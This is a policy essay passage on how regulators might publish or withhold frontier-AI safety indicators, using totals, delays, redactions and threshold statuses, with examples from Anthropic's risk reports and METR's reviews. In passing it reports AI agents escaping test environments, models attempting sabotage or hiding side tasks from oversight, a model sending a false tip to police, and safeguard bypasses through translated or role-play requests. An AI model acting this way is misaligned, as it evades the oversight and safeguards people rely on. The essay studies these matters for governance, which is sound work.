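Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect companies' secrets, but this secrecy must not hinder enforcement. Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that in practice this duty favours companies, because regulators may request only what is "strictly necessary" while a company can claim secrecy with little proof. He fears that regulators will spend their time fighting for access. This worry applies less to the biggest developers that signed the EU's code of practice, since they have to send the AI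 Office their full reports anyway. But Gauci is right that the Act doesn't clearly separate giving information to a regulator from making it public, and a trade secret can survive being shared with a regulator.

### Help for attackers

The test is whether the figure would change the target, method or timing of somebody who wants to break into the developer's systems or get past its safeguards, and whether that person could easily have found it out themselves. The US nuclear regulator withheld its security indicators for fear of helping an attacker, although its own staff later wanted to publish the results again.

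Anyone with a laptop can probe a released AI model, unlike a nuclear plant. In the earlier example, two developers' safeguards let through 10 and 40 of the same 1,000 dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working against the first developer's model and 4% against the second's, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts on the first or 17 on the second. An attacker could make either number of attempts in an afternoon, so publishing the totals would give them little extra help.

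The totals matter more if developers close suspicious accounts quickly. An attacker who gets 20 attempts before a ban has an 18% chance of success against the first company and a 56% chance against the second. That gives the attacker a reason to try the second company, and it is a fair argument for letting that company fix its safeguard before the figure is published.

The case for secrecy is much clearer for a breakdown by type of attack. If readers learned that most of the 40 successful requests were in languages other than English, they would know to translate their own. The same goes for figures about defences that outsiders can't easily probe, such as how long intruders typically go unnoticed on the network that stores a model's weights. A thief could use that figure to estimate how much time they would have.

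Security doesn't justify keeping last year's count of agents that escaped from test environments confidential. The agents started inside, so an outsider can't learn from the count how to get in, and the developer has had time to fix the flaws the agents used.

### Dangerous knowledge

Publishing an indicator can create an information hazard even if nobody attacks the developer, because the result might teach someone how to cause harm. AI developers raise this concern most often about biology. A useful test is whether the figure is dangerous by itself or only alongside the method that produced it.

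Researchers who test models on biology already publish results while withholding sensitive details. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) asks 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen for their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The researchers published the scores but kept the full question set private. Readers can therefore learn that a model outperforms most specialists on the test without learning how to grow a virus.

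Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it tested whether its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It reported that participants with the model did about 2.5 times as well as those with only the internet, but it didn't publish the participants' plans.

Unlike an overall score measured against experts, scores for each step of making a particular pathogen justify secrecy, even as bare numbers. A would-be attacker could use them to see which steps an AI system could coach them through and which still need a skilled accomplice.

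One objection is that an overall score could still steer a malicious person to the most capable model. The concern is most serious for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can take it back or add safeguards later. But health officials and companies that sell made-to-order DNA can use the same score as a warning, and they probably need it more than an attacker who can already read capability rankings.

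Outside experts can't check the result if the method is private, so someone with permission to see the questions has to check it for them.

### Candour and the aviation reports

The case for protecting reports usually starts with aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

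The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has no recent violations, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

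The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early years and has lately received more than 9,000 a month, for a total of over two million since 1976. Many people have been willing to report their own mistakes under this arrangement.

The figures don't show how much of that willingness comes from confidentiality. The main protections have changed little since the system's early years, so they can't explain most of the growth. That growth more likely came from more flights, online forms and airlines' own reporting schemes, which pass reports on to NASA. There is also no similar system without protection to compare it with. NASA warns that its counts show only the minimum number of times a problem happened, not how common it is.

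NASA publishes the reports it receives through its Aviation Safety Reporting System in a database that anyone can search, with the names removed. People who cite the system as a reason for secrecy tend to leave this out. Pilots get anonymity and protection from punishment, and the agency they most need protection from is the regulator. If AI companies want the same terms, the argument supports hiding names and limiting penalties more than hiding what happened.

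Pilots are also individuals worried about their careers, whereas a frontier developer is a company that automatically records much of what its systems do. The candour argument therefore depends on whether the person who creates the record could leave something out. An engineer who gave an agent too much access and caught the mistake in time could easily say nothing, so a count that depends on such reports may need to stay confidential. A log of every action that a monitor blocked doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, so candour is a poor reason to withhold it.

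A company could still set its monitor to record less, or stop running a test that might embarrass it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop on modelling AI risks worried that developers already highlight their good examples and not their failures. Confidential filing might reduce that bias, but only if the regulator specifies what the company must count.

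A promise of secrecy made to encourage candour can be hard to withdraw. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay, if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law stopped making that promise. In 2002 another federal court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy.

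California's promise to keep internal-use summaries confidential could have the same effect. If the state later decided to publish the summaries, it would be safer publishing future filings than those it already held.

### Racing

Some people worry that publishing how far one developer has automated its research would push other developers to hurry and cut corners on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model of a race and found that the risk increases as developers know more about each other's capabilities.

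In the model, each developer has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a developer down, so the one with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance of a catastrophe is one minus the winner's care. In one example, there are two developers whose skill could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and each would find a rival's safe victory no better than a catastrophe.

If neither developer knows its own skill or its rival's, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of catastrophe. If both know both skill levels, the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead, because if it took more, a rival taking no care could overtake it. The average lead is 0.2, so the average chance of catastrophe rises to 80%. A leader that knew it was 0.5 ahead would take more care than one that didn't know its lead. Publication therefore increases the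 risk only in close races, and the race between today's leading developers looks fairly close.

These percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The model has no regulator who could see the figures and step in, and it compares knowing nothing with knowing everything. Real developers hire each other's staff and test each other's models, so they already know a good deal about each other.

Secrecy can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. Fear of a Soviet lead had helped drive American spending, although the United States kept building missiles after it learned that the lead did not exist.

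The test is whether publishing an indicator would lead a rival to spend more or launch sooner. A current, exact measure of how much AI has sped up a company's research, broken down by type of work, could well do so, because it would show rivals how much they were losing by waiting and where to start. The number of times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment would give rivals no reason to hurry, and might make some more cautious.

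Anthropic's 26% falls in between. It is a sign that automation is going well, but it is the company's own rating and doesn't show how much faster the work went. There is no public evidence that a rival changed its plans because of it. If racing is the concern, telling only the regulator avoids most of the danger, and the regulator could use the figure to slow everyone down.

### Embarrassment

Many figures pass none of these tests, but a company may still want to hide them because they look bad. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) separates trade secrets from information that companies keep quiet although it has no real commercial value, such as evidence of illegal payments or breaches of safety law. Embarrassment isn't a legal ground for secrecy, but the *Argus Leader* ruling can protect an embarrassing figure if it counts as commercial and the company has always kept it private.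 The company no longer has to show that release would cause competitive harm.

One way to tell whether a company is keeping an indicator confidential out of embarrassment is to ask whether it would object to publishing a good figure. If a developer announces its safeguard's failure rate when the rate falls but calls it a trade secret when it rises, its reason is embarrassment. The reason Chan and colleagues gave for treating AI subversion incidents as sensitive, that they could shake confidence in a company's products, is also partly about embarrassment. One purpose of publication is to let customers lose confidence in an unsafe product.

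Companies have a fair complaint if a published figure would mislead, for example because a rival with a laxer monitor blocks fewer actions and looks safer. The remedy is a common definition of the indicator. Keeping both figures confidential would leave the laxer company with no reason to improve.

### Who decides whether the reason is good

SB 53 lets developers remove passages from their public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It doesn't list candour or racing as reasons for removal. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original for five years.

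Writing in September 2025 about bills then before four states, Hattingh objected mainly that developers would judge their own trade secret claims. A company that can argue that something is a trade secret has every reason to remove it, and nobody has to check. California's bill did not even let officials ask for the unredacted text, as the other three did. The Illinois and Michigan bills required yearly outside audits, but he doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim.

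He also thinks an honest confidentiality claim can defeat the purpose of disclosure. Suppose a developer invents an efficient new safety test that a rival could reproduce once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers no way to judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh proposes that developers be barred from using trade-secret claims to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it on security grounds. Under the same proposal, a developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them, hear the developer's side, and have it publish a corrected version. US law on hazardous chemicals already works somewhat like this, and it lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

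Margoni and King want much the same in Europe. They rely on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a credit-scoring firm that wouldn't explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The ruling requires an authority or court to weigh a firm's claim that its method is a trade secret, rather than take the firm's word for it. The case was about data protection, but Margoni and King argue that AI companies should also have to prove their need for secrecy to an authority, which would decide and record its reasons so that someone can review them. Gauci would add a deadline, giving companies 30 days to back up a claim before the regulator automatically gets access in a secure setting.

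Reviewing confidentiality claims takes staff time, which was one of the NRC's objections to publishing redacted security reports. Indicators should take less time to review than long reports, because there are few large developers and a regulator could decide once for each type of figure instead of every quarter.

Regulators may also have more freedom to publish than they assume. Morten argues that US federal agencies can generally disclose even genuine trade secrets if they take some preparatory steps, though they may have to pay compensation. He thinks most scholars and officials believe the opposite. He names the Environmental Protection Agency, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the agencies with broad powers to disclose, and the Federal Trade Commission as an important agency whose powers Congress has restricted.

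His best example is from 1941, when FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop played down the problem and tried to keep its manufacturing process secret. The FDA told the press anyway, and disclosed that machines making tablets of two different drugs stood side by side. Winthrop reformed its factory, and the FDA tightened its rules for the whole industry.

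For information with real commercial value, Morten proposes what he calls "gardens" instead of publication. An agency would admit researchers and journalists on conditions and keep competitors out. This would suit the 1,000 test requests used to measure a safeguard's failure rate. The rate would be public, and researchers could check the requests without exposing them to attackers.

His legal argument covers only federal agencies, not state ones such as California's emergency office, and it depends on the law that governs each agency. If Congress makes the Commerce Department the recipient of AI incident reports, as Anthropic's draft bill proposes, how freely the department can publish them will depend on the confidentiality rules Congress writes.

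## Publishing totals, late figures, redacted reports or a status only

A good reason for secrecy often applies to only part of what a company files. Rivals might exploit a figure if they knew which company it came from or if it were recent, and an attacker might need its exact value or the method behind it. A regulator can withhold that part and publish the rest as a total without names, a figure released after a delay, a report with passages removed, or only whether the figure is above or below a threshold. Each of these can reveal more than the regulator intended, and each leaves a company some way to look better than it is.

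### Totals and the p% rule

Suppose that in one year five developers, A to E, had 12, 9, 5, 3 and 1 incidents in which an AI agent got past its controls, and a regulator publishes only the total, 30. A legislator can compare that with the previous year's total to see whether the problem is growing. But a hospital choosing between A and E can't tell from the total that A had twelve times as many incidents as E.

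Each developer learns more from the total than the public does, because it can subtract its own figure. B knows that the other four had 30 − 9 = 21 incidents between them, so A had at most 21. The other three companies get a higher limit for A, whose true figure is 12, because they have less to subtract.

Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they publish, say, the sales of an industry in a town with one big factory. Many of them use the p% rule, under which a total is unsafe to publish if

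T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

Here T is the total, x1 is the largest contribution and x2 is the next largest. The left side is the sum of all the other contributions, which is also how much B overestimates A's figure. The agency chooses p. At p = 10, the rule blocks any total that would let B estimate A's figure to within 10%.

US agencies took their guidance on such methods from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), which the committee has since replaced with an online toolkit. Statistics Netherlands also includes the p% rule in its methods. The table applies the rule to the incident counts and to made-up computing power figures for four companies.

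| | Incidents | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 12, 9, 5, 3, 1 | 60, 35, 3, 2 |
| Total (T) | 30 | 100 |
| Smaller contributors' sum (T − x1 − x2) | 9 | 5 |
| 10% of the largest (x1) | 1.2 | 6 |
| Result at p = 10 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Runner-up's upper limit for the largest | 21, when the truth is 12 | 65, when the truth is 60 |

The incident total passes easily. The computing total fails because the company with 35 can subtract its own figure from 100 and work out that the leader has at most 65, which is about 8% above the leader's actual figure.

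The p% rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies. *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions* (O'Malley and Ernst, 2007) discusses a stricter version for when rivals can already estimate the smaller contributions to within q%. The total is then unsafe if q% of the smaller contributors' sum is less than p% of the largest figure. If B could estimate the combined incidents of C, D and E to within 10%, its error would be at most 0.9, which is less than 1.2, so the incident total would fail too. B could hardly estimate incidents that closely when nobody outside the other companies saw them, but it might be able to for computing power, some of which outsiders can estimate from public sources.

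When a total fails a disclosure test, a statistical office can leave the cell blank or merge it with a neighbouring one, for example by combining the figures for two towns. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on disclosure control, concentrates on the first method. A regulator of frontier AI has only one group of five to eight large developers, so it has no other cell to merge with. If two developers hold most of the total, the regulator can only leave the cell blank or choose another form of release.

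### When the group changes

The p% rule applies to one total at a time, but a regulator will publish a new total every year. Suppose F joins the five developers and the total rises from 30 to 37. The new total easily passes the rule, but if the other five developers' counts didn't change, anyone can subtract last year's total and learn that F had exactly 7 incidents. Nobody can be sure that the other counts didn't change, which gives F some protection, though not much if its rivals tend to report similar numbers each year.

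The regulator could leave F out of the published total until another newcomer arrives, or publish the old group's total and the new group's total a year apart. Either choice leaves the count incomplete for a while. The same problem arises when a company leaves the group.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in a total. If A cut its incidents from 12 to 4 while E's rose from 1 to 9, the total would stay at 30. A would get no credit for improving, and E's customers would not know that its incidents had risen. This is the main objection to using totals to change companies' conduct. Customers, investors and newspapers can only put pressure on a company they can name, so the worst performer benefits most from a total.

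When some companies voluntarily publish their own counts, the total reveals more about those that don't. If A, B and C all published theirs, the remaining 4 would belong to D and E, and each could work out the other's exact figure by subtracting its own. That might persuade D and E to publish as well.

California's yearly summary of incident reports will take this form, and a total of one incident that newspapers have already covered would conceal nothing.

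### Random noise and rounding

Some statistical agencies protect people's privacy by adding a random number to each total before publishing it. The US Census Bureau did this with the 2020 census, using a method called differential privacy. A parameter, usually written ε, limits how much any one contributor can change the probability of a given published result. At ε = 1, adding or removing one contributor can change that probability by a factor of at most about 2.7.

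The method works well for data on millions of people but badly for data on five companies. The size of the noise depends on the largest contribution any one member could make, divided by ε. If the regulator assumes no developer will have more than 20 incidents and sets ε at 1, the usual version of the method, which draws noise from a Laplace distribution, uses a scale of 20. The standard deviation of the noise is then 20 × √2, or about 28, on a true total of 30.

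About one published total in nine would be negative. The noise would hide F's arrival with seven incidents, as intended, but it would also hide a disaster. The difference between two years' noisy totals would have a standard deviation of 40, so a doubling of real incidents from 30 to 60 would look like an ordinary fluctuation. The same noise would hardly matter on a total of 30,000, where it would be about 0.1%.

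The regulator could reduce the noise by raising ε. At ε = 10 the standard deviation falls to a tolerable 2.8, but the limit on what readers can infer about a company rises to a factor of about 22,000, which offers almost no protection. Readers could also average the noise away if the regulator drew fresh noise every quarter for figures that barely changed. Even without raising ε, the standard deviation of the average would fall from 28 to seven after 16 quarters.

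Rounding is cruder but probably more useful here. If the regulator rounds to the nearest ten, 30 stays 30 and 37 becomes 40. Assuming the others were steady, readers can then tell only that F had between 1 and 19 incidents. But a rise from 34 to 35 would appear as a jump of ten.

### Late figures

Banks that need cash urgently can borrow from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through its discount window. Bankers dislike being seen to borrow this way because depositors may take it as a sign of trouble. The Fed publishes its total lending every week, so the public can soon see that banks are in trouble but not which ones. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it publishes each borrower's name and the size and terms of the loan about two years after the loan. Around the end of March 2025, it named the banks that had borrowed in the panic of March 2023.

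Disclosure delays are much shorter in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the technical details. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

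The Fed waits until depositors have no reason to run, and the borrower doesn't have to do anything in the meantime. Project Zero's delay gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason to hurry, since the details come out whether or not the repair is ready. Project Zero's deadline is the better model for a weakness in an AI safeguard, while the Fed's delay is closer to what a developer would want for a figure that is merely embarrassing.

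A regulator also has to decide when the clock for publication starts. If it starts at the repair, a developer that never repairs the weakness never has to publish. If it starts at the event, the developer may lose much of its time before it knows about the event. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 90-day clock that started with the tip would have left it roughly one month. Project Zero starts the clock when it tells the software's maker about a flaw. The equivalent for AI would be the day the developer discovers the problem.

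#### How fast a figure goes out of date

AI progress is usually measured by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it doubles three times in a year, so a figure published a year late describes systems that could handle tasks one eighth as long as those current systems can handle.

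The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The trend is based on measurements by METR, whose *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The table shows task length on the day of measurement as a share of task length on the day of publication.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
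| 30 days | 79% | 84% | 90% |
| 90 days | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 12 months | 6% | 13% | 28% |
| 24 months | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |

The percentages are approximate. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have already reached that level. The tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can do a task eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Even on the slowest trend, though, a 12-month delay means the public reads about systems that can do tasks only a little over a quarter as long as current systems can.

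Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions and governments should track several indicators in real time. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

Developers' own reports already come out weeks after the period they cover. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its first sabotage risk report on August 20 and finished the report 67 days later, on October 26. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now allows at most 30 days between the date a risk report covers and its publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) remarked that the 30-day gap in the August 2026 report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

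Rapid progress also weakens the case for long secrecy. If a year-old figure describes obsolete systems, it can't help a rival much. A developer's claim that its research is moving too fast for old figures to be informative is therefore a reason to publish them.

Some figures remain useful to the public after they stop being useful to competitors. A two-year-old record of how long a developer took to notice that its agents had escaped still shows whether the regulator knew and how it responded. Delayed publication is therefore more useful for judging past conduct than for choosing a supplier today.

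A long delay also weakens the pressure to improve, because managers may not worry about a number that will come out after they have changed jobs or sold their shares. A company can ask for more time, but the Fed's borrowers cannot, because the law fixes the date and nobody has to approve the release. If developers can apply for extensions, the figures that come out on time will tend to be the good ones.

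### Redacted reports that an outsider has read in full

Readers of a redacted report can't know whether the missing passages would change its conclusion. Someone who has read the full report can tell them without revealing what was removed. Anthropic has tried this several times, with METR reading the full report.

Its first attempt was the 2025 report, which argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to judge the redactions on four points:

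- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons were right;
- whether the removals struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be reasonably confident that the text had no unmarked cuts.

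Two of the missing items did matter to METR's conclusions: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4, and an explanation of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but suggested that it summarise them. The final version told the public that METR had received the estimate and some of the details. Readers knew that this evidence existed and that a sceptical outsider had found it good enough, but they couldn't assess it themselves.

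METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, counts five redacted passages, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth. It thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

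These corrections, which nobody could have made from the public version, are small and mildly reassuring about Anthropic's honesty in using the labels.

#### Facts that never reached the report

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned its most interesting facts from the answers. Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that a basic check by hand had found nothing worse there than elsewhere. It also told METR that an experiment testing whether models could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method, and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse than its published score suggests.

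That second admission made METR a little less worried about the model's stealth and a little more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. Neither admission was in the sabotage report. METR's four tests cover only passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included everything it had said in private. A company could therefore leave a bad figure out of the first draft without having to redact it or give a reason.

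A report can leave the public poorly informed even if nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that had no redactions but relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic withheld a whole appendix. The contents page lists it only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that it exists but not what it is about.

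Anthropic went further in its August 2026 report and redacted one incident in full. It had asked its own model, Mythos 5, to search internal messages, documents and code and check whether the draft left out or concealed too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model's review called the redacted incident one of the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident redacted.

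It is hard to know how much weight to give this. The reviewer was an Anthropic model assessing a report on similar models, and it took 24 minutes. Still, it had seen the incident, and it argued against Anthropic's decision. An outside person with the same access could settle the matter. The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors has the power to ask for one but had not done so.

#### When outsiders get to read the full text

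Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for redacting. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". In its Mythos Preview report, Anthropic added that it withholds commercial information when the public benefit would not justify disclosing it.

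The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is "significantly redacted". It sensibly defines a report as significantly redacted if the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion. But Anthropic's own chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or the trust decides whether a report fits the definition. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

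An outside reviewer who depends on the company's goodwill may also hold back. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave partway through without the public finding out. METR admitted that needing good relations with the companies had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central.

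METR deserves credit for being open about this, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which improved on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But the absence of complaints about redactions does not show that there was nothing to complain about. All four companies stayed to the end, though if one had left because the findings were bad, the published report would have looked much the same with three companies.

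#### Numbers that readers can restore

Redacting a number takes more care than redacting a sentence, because readers may be able to calculate it from the figures that remain. Suppose a developer reports that 40 of 1,000 dangerous requests got past its safeguard: 26 in languages other than English, nine using role-play, and a blacked-out number using a third technique. Subtracting 26 and nine from 40 gives five. To hide the five, the developer has to black out another row or remove the total. Statistical offices routinely do this when they blank out cells in a table, but an AI developer's lawyers may not think of it.

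### A status without the figure

The US nuclear regulator publishes only a status for plant security, either green or "greater than green", so the public can tell which side of the threshold a plant is on but not how close it is.

How far an indicator is from a threshold can matter more than which side it is on. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If a regulator had used that threshold and published only whether Claude led more than half of Anthropic's research, readers would not have seen the share rise from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, because the answer would have been "no" both times.

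In the quarter when the answer changed to "yes", the status would come close to revealing the figure that the regulator wanted to protect, because the share would have to be at least 50% and probably not far above it. A status hides the figure best when the figure is far from the threshold, which is also when the public learns least.

Adding thresholds makes a published status more informative. With thresholds at 10%, 25% and 50%, the same series would have moved up two bands between February and August, and people would have asked why. An arrow showing whether the figure is rising or falling would also help, while revealing little more. But each extra band narrows the range the figure could be in, so at some point the regulator might as well publish the figure.

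#### Crossing the line by chance

Test results vary from one quarter to the next even if nothing has changed. If the regulator warns the public whenever a safeguard lets through more than ten of 1,000 dangerous requests, a developer whose true failure rate is exactly 1% will trigger a warning by chance in about 42% of quarters. Its status would change often, and each change would look like a change in its safeguards.

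The regulator could wait for two bad quarters in a row before reporting a deterioration. This cuts the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of quarters to about 17%, but it delays the report of a real deterioration by a quarter. Using more test requests would avoid the delay but cost more.

#### How a change of status becomes news

Anthropic's one-word rating of the danger from its models is also a status, although it comes with a long report. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, the risk that models will cause serious harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put the change in its headline, and The Next Web reported that most other coverage also led with it.

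Someone who read only the headline could miss that the new rating partly reflected a drop in Anthropic's confidence. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had raised the level because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. thezvi thought this uncertainty alone justified "low", even for somebody who accepted most of Anthropic's arguments.

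The Next Web argued that the report's most serious disclosure was that the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so finding a dangerous conversation would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

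Anthropic then had a model search all of the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. That makes serious harm unlikely, but the company wrote that finding the gap had made it think other unknown gaps of this sort were more likely. An indicator such as the share of traffic that passes through the filters might have revealed the gap months earlier, if the total had included the contractor platforms. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered them as a source of risk.

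#### Moving the line

A developer that sets its own threshold can change its status by changing only the threshold. In the same report, Anthropic reworded its threshold for models that help people make novel chemical or biological weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

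Under the old wording, the status would arguably have changed. People could see this because Anthropic published the report along with its verdict. If it had published only "below threshold" before and after the change in wording, readers would have taken the unchanged status as good news.

The new wording may well be better, since "significantly help" is vague and a search engine might meet that standard. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so while a model is close to the threshold. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he now expects any frontier developer to adjust the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, but he objects that nobody can rely on the thresholds themselves.

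A regulator could deal with much of this by setting the thresholds itself and publishing them in advance. When it has to reword one, it could publish the status under both versions for a year. Anthropic did something similar with its rating when it revised its February assessment from "very low" to "low" based on what it had since found.

Companies can also try to stay just below a reporting threshold. If the public hears about incidents only once there are ten, the person who classifies the tenth has a strong reason to call it something else. Publishing the count makes that reason much weaker, because ten looks only slightly worse than nine.

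### How the four forms compare

| Form | Secrecy kept | Use to the public | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Good if there are many companies of similar size; poor if one or two dominate or the group changes | Shows whether the industry's problem is growing; no help in choosing or blaming a company | Moderate: the worst performer can hide behind the others |
| Delayed figure | Complete until the date, then none | Good for judging past conduct; weak for current decisions, especially after a year | Low if the law fixes the date; high if companies can ask for more time |
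| Redacted report | Good for methods, if no one can restore the missing numbers by subtraction | High if the figures and reasoning stay in; hard to judge otherwise | High unless an independent reader sees the full text, and even then a company can leave things out |
| Status only | Good far from the threshold; poor at the moment of crossing | Shows when to start asking questions; hides most trends | High if the company sets the threshold; moderate if the regulator does |

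Regulators can combine these forms, as the Fed does by publishing totals weekly and names later. Since 2025, Project Zero has also published a status notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, giving the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline. The details come later, so customers of a slow maker can start complaining before they are out.

Forms of release that are safe separately can also reveal a company's figure when combined. Suppose the regulator in the example of five developers with 30 incidents also publishes which companies had ten or more, and only A did. B already knew that A had at most 21, and now it knows that A had at least ten. If last year's named figures then come out on schedule and show 5, 3 and 1 for C, D and E, B can guess that those figures haven't changed much, subtract them too, and arrive at A's 12. The total passed the p% rule, but together with the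 status and the old figures it gave B the answer. A regulator that uses more than one form for the same indicator therefore has to test the releases together, from the point of view of the best-informed rival.

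## Deciding which indicators to publish and in what form

To choose how to release an indicator, a regulator has to know who will use it, how much detail they need, and which part of it someone could misuse. Three 2026 papers address this for frontier AI. All three focus on companies' use of AI in their own research, and none specifies which figures on its list the public should see.

### Three proposals from 2026

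In March, Chan and colleagues rated the sensitivity of fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether oversight keeps up.

| Sensitivity | Measures |
|---|---|
| Low | Scores on tests of AI research skill; staff surveys on AI use and productivity |
| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; how often oversight catches a model told to misbehave; misalignment test scores; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
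| Moderate | Computing costs as a share of research spending (the "capital share") |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-produced work; AI subversion incidents; number and performance of researchers; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| High | AI use in high-stakes decisions; how a company divides its computing power |

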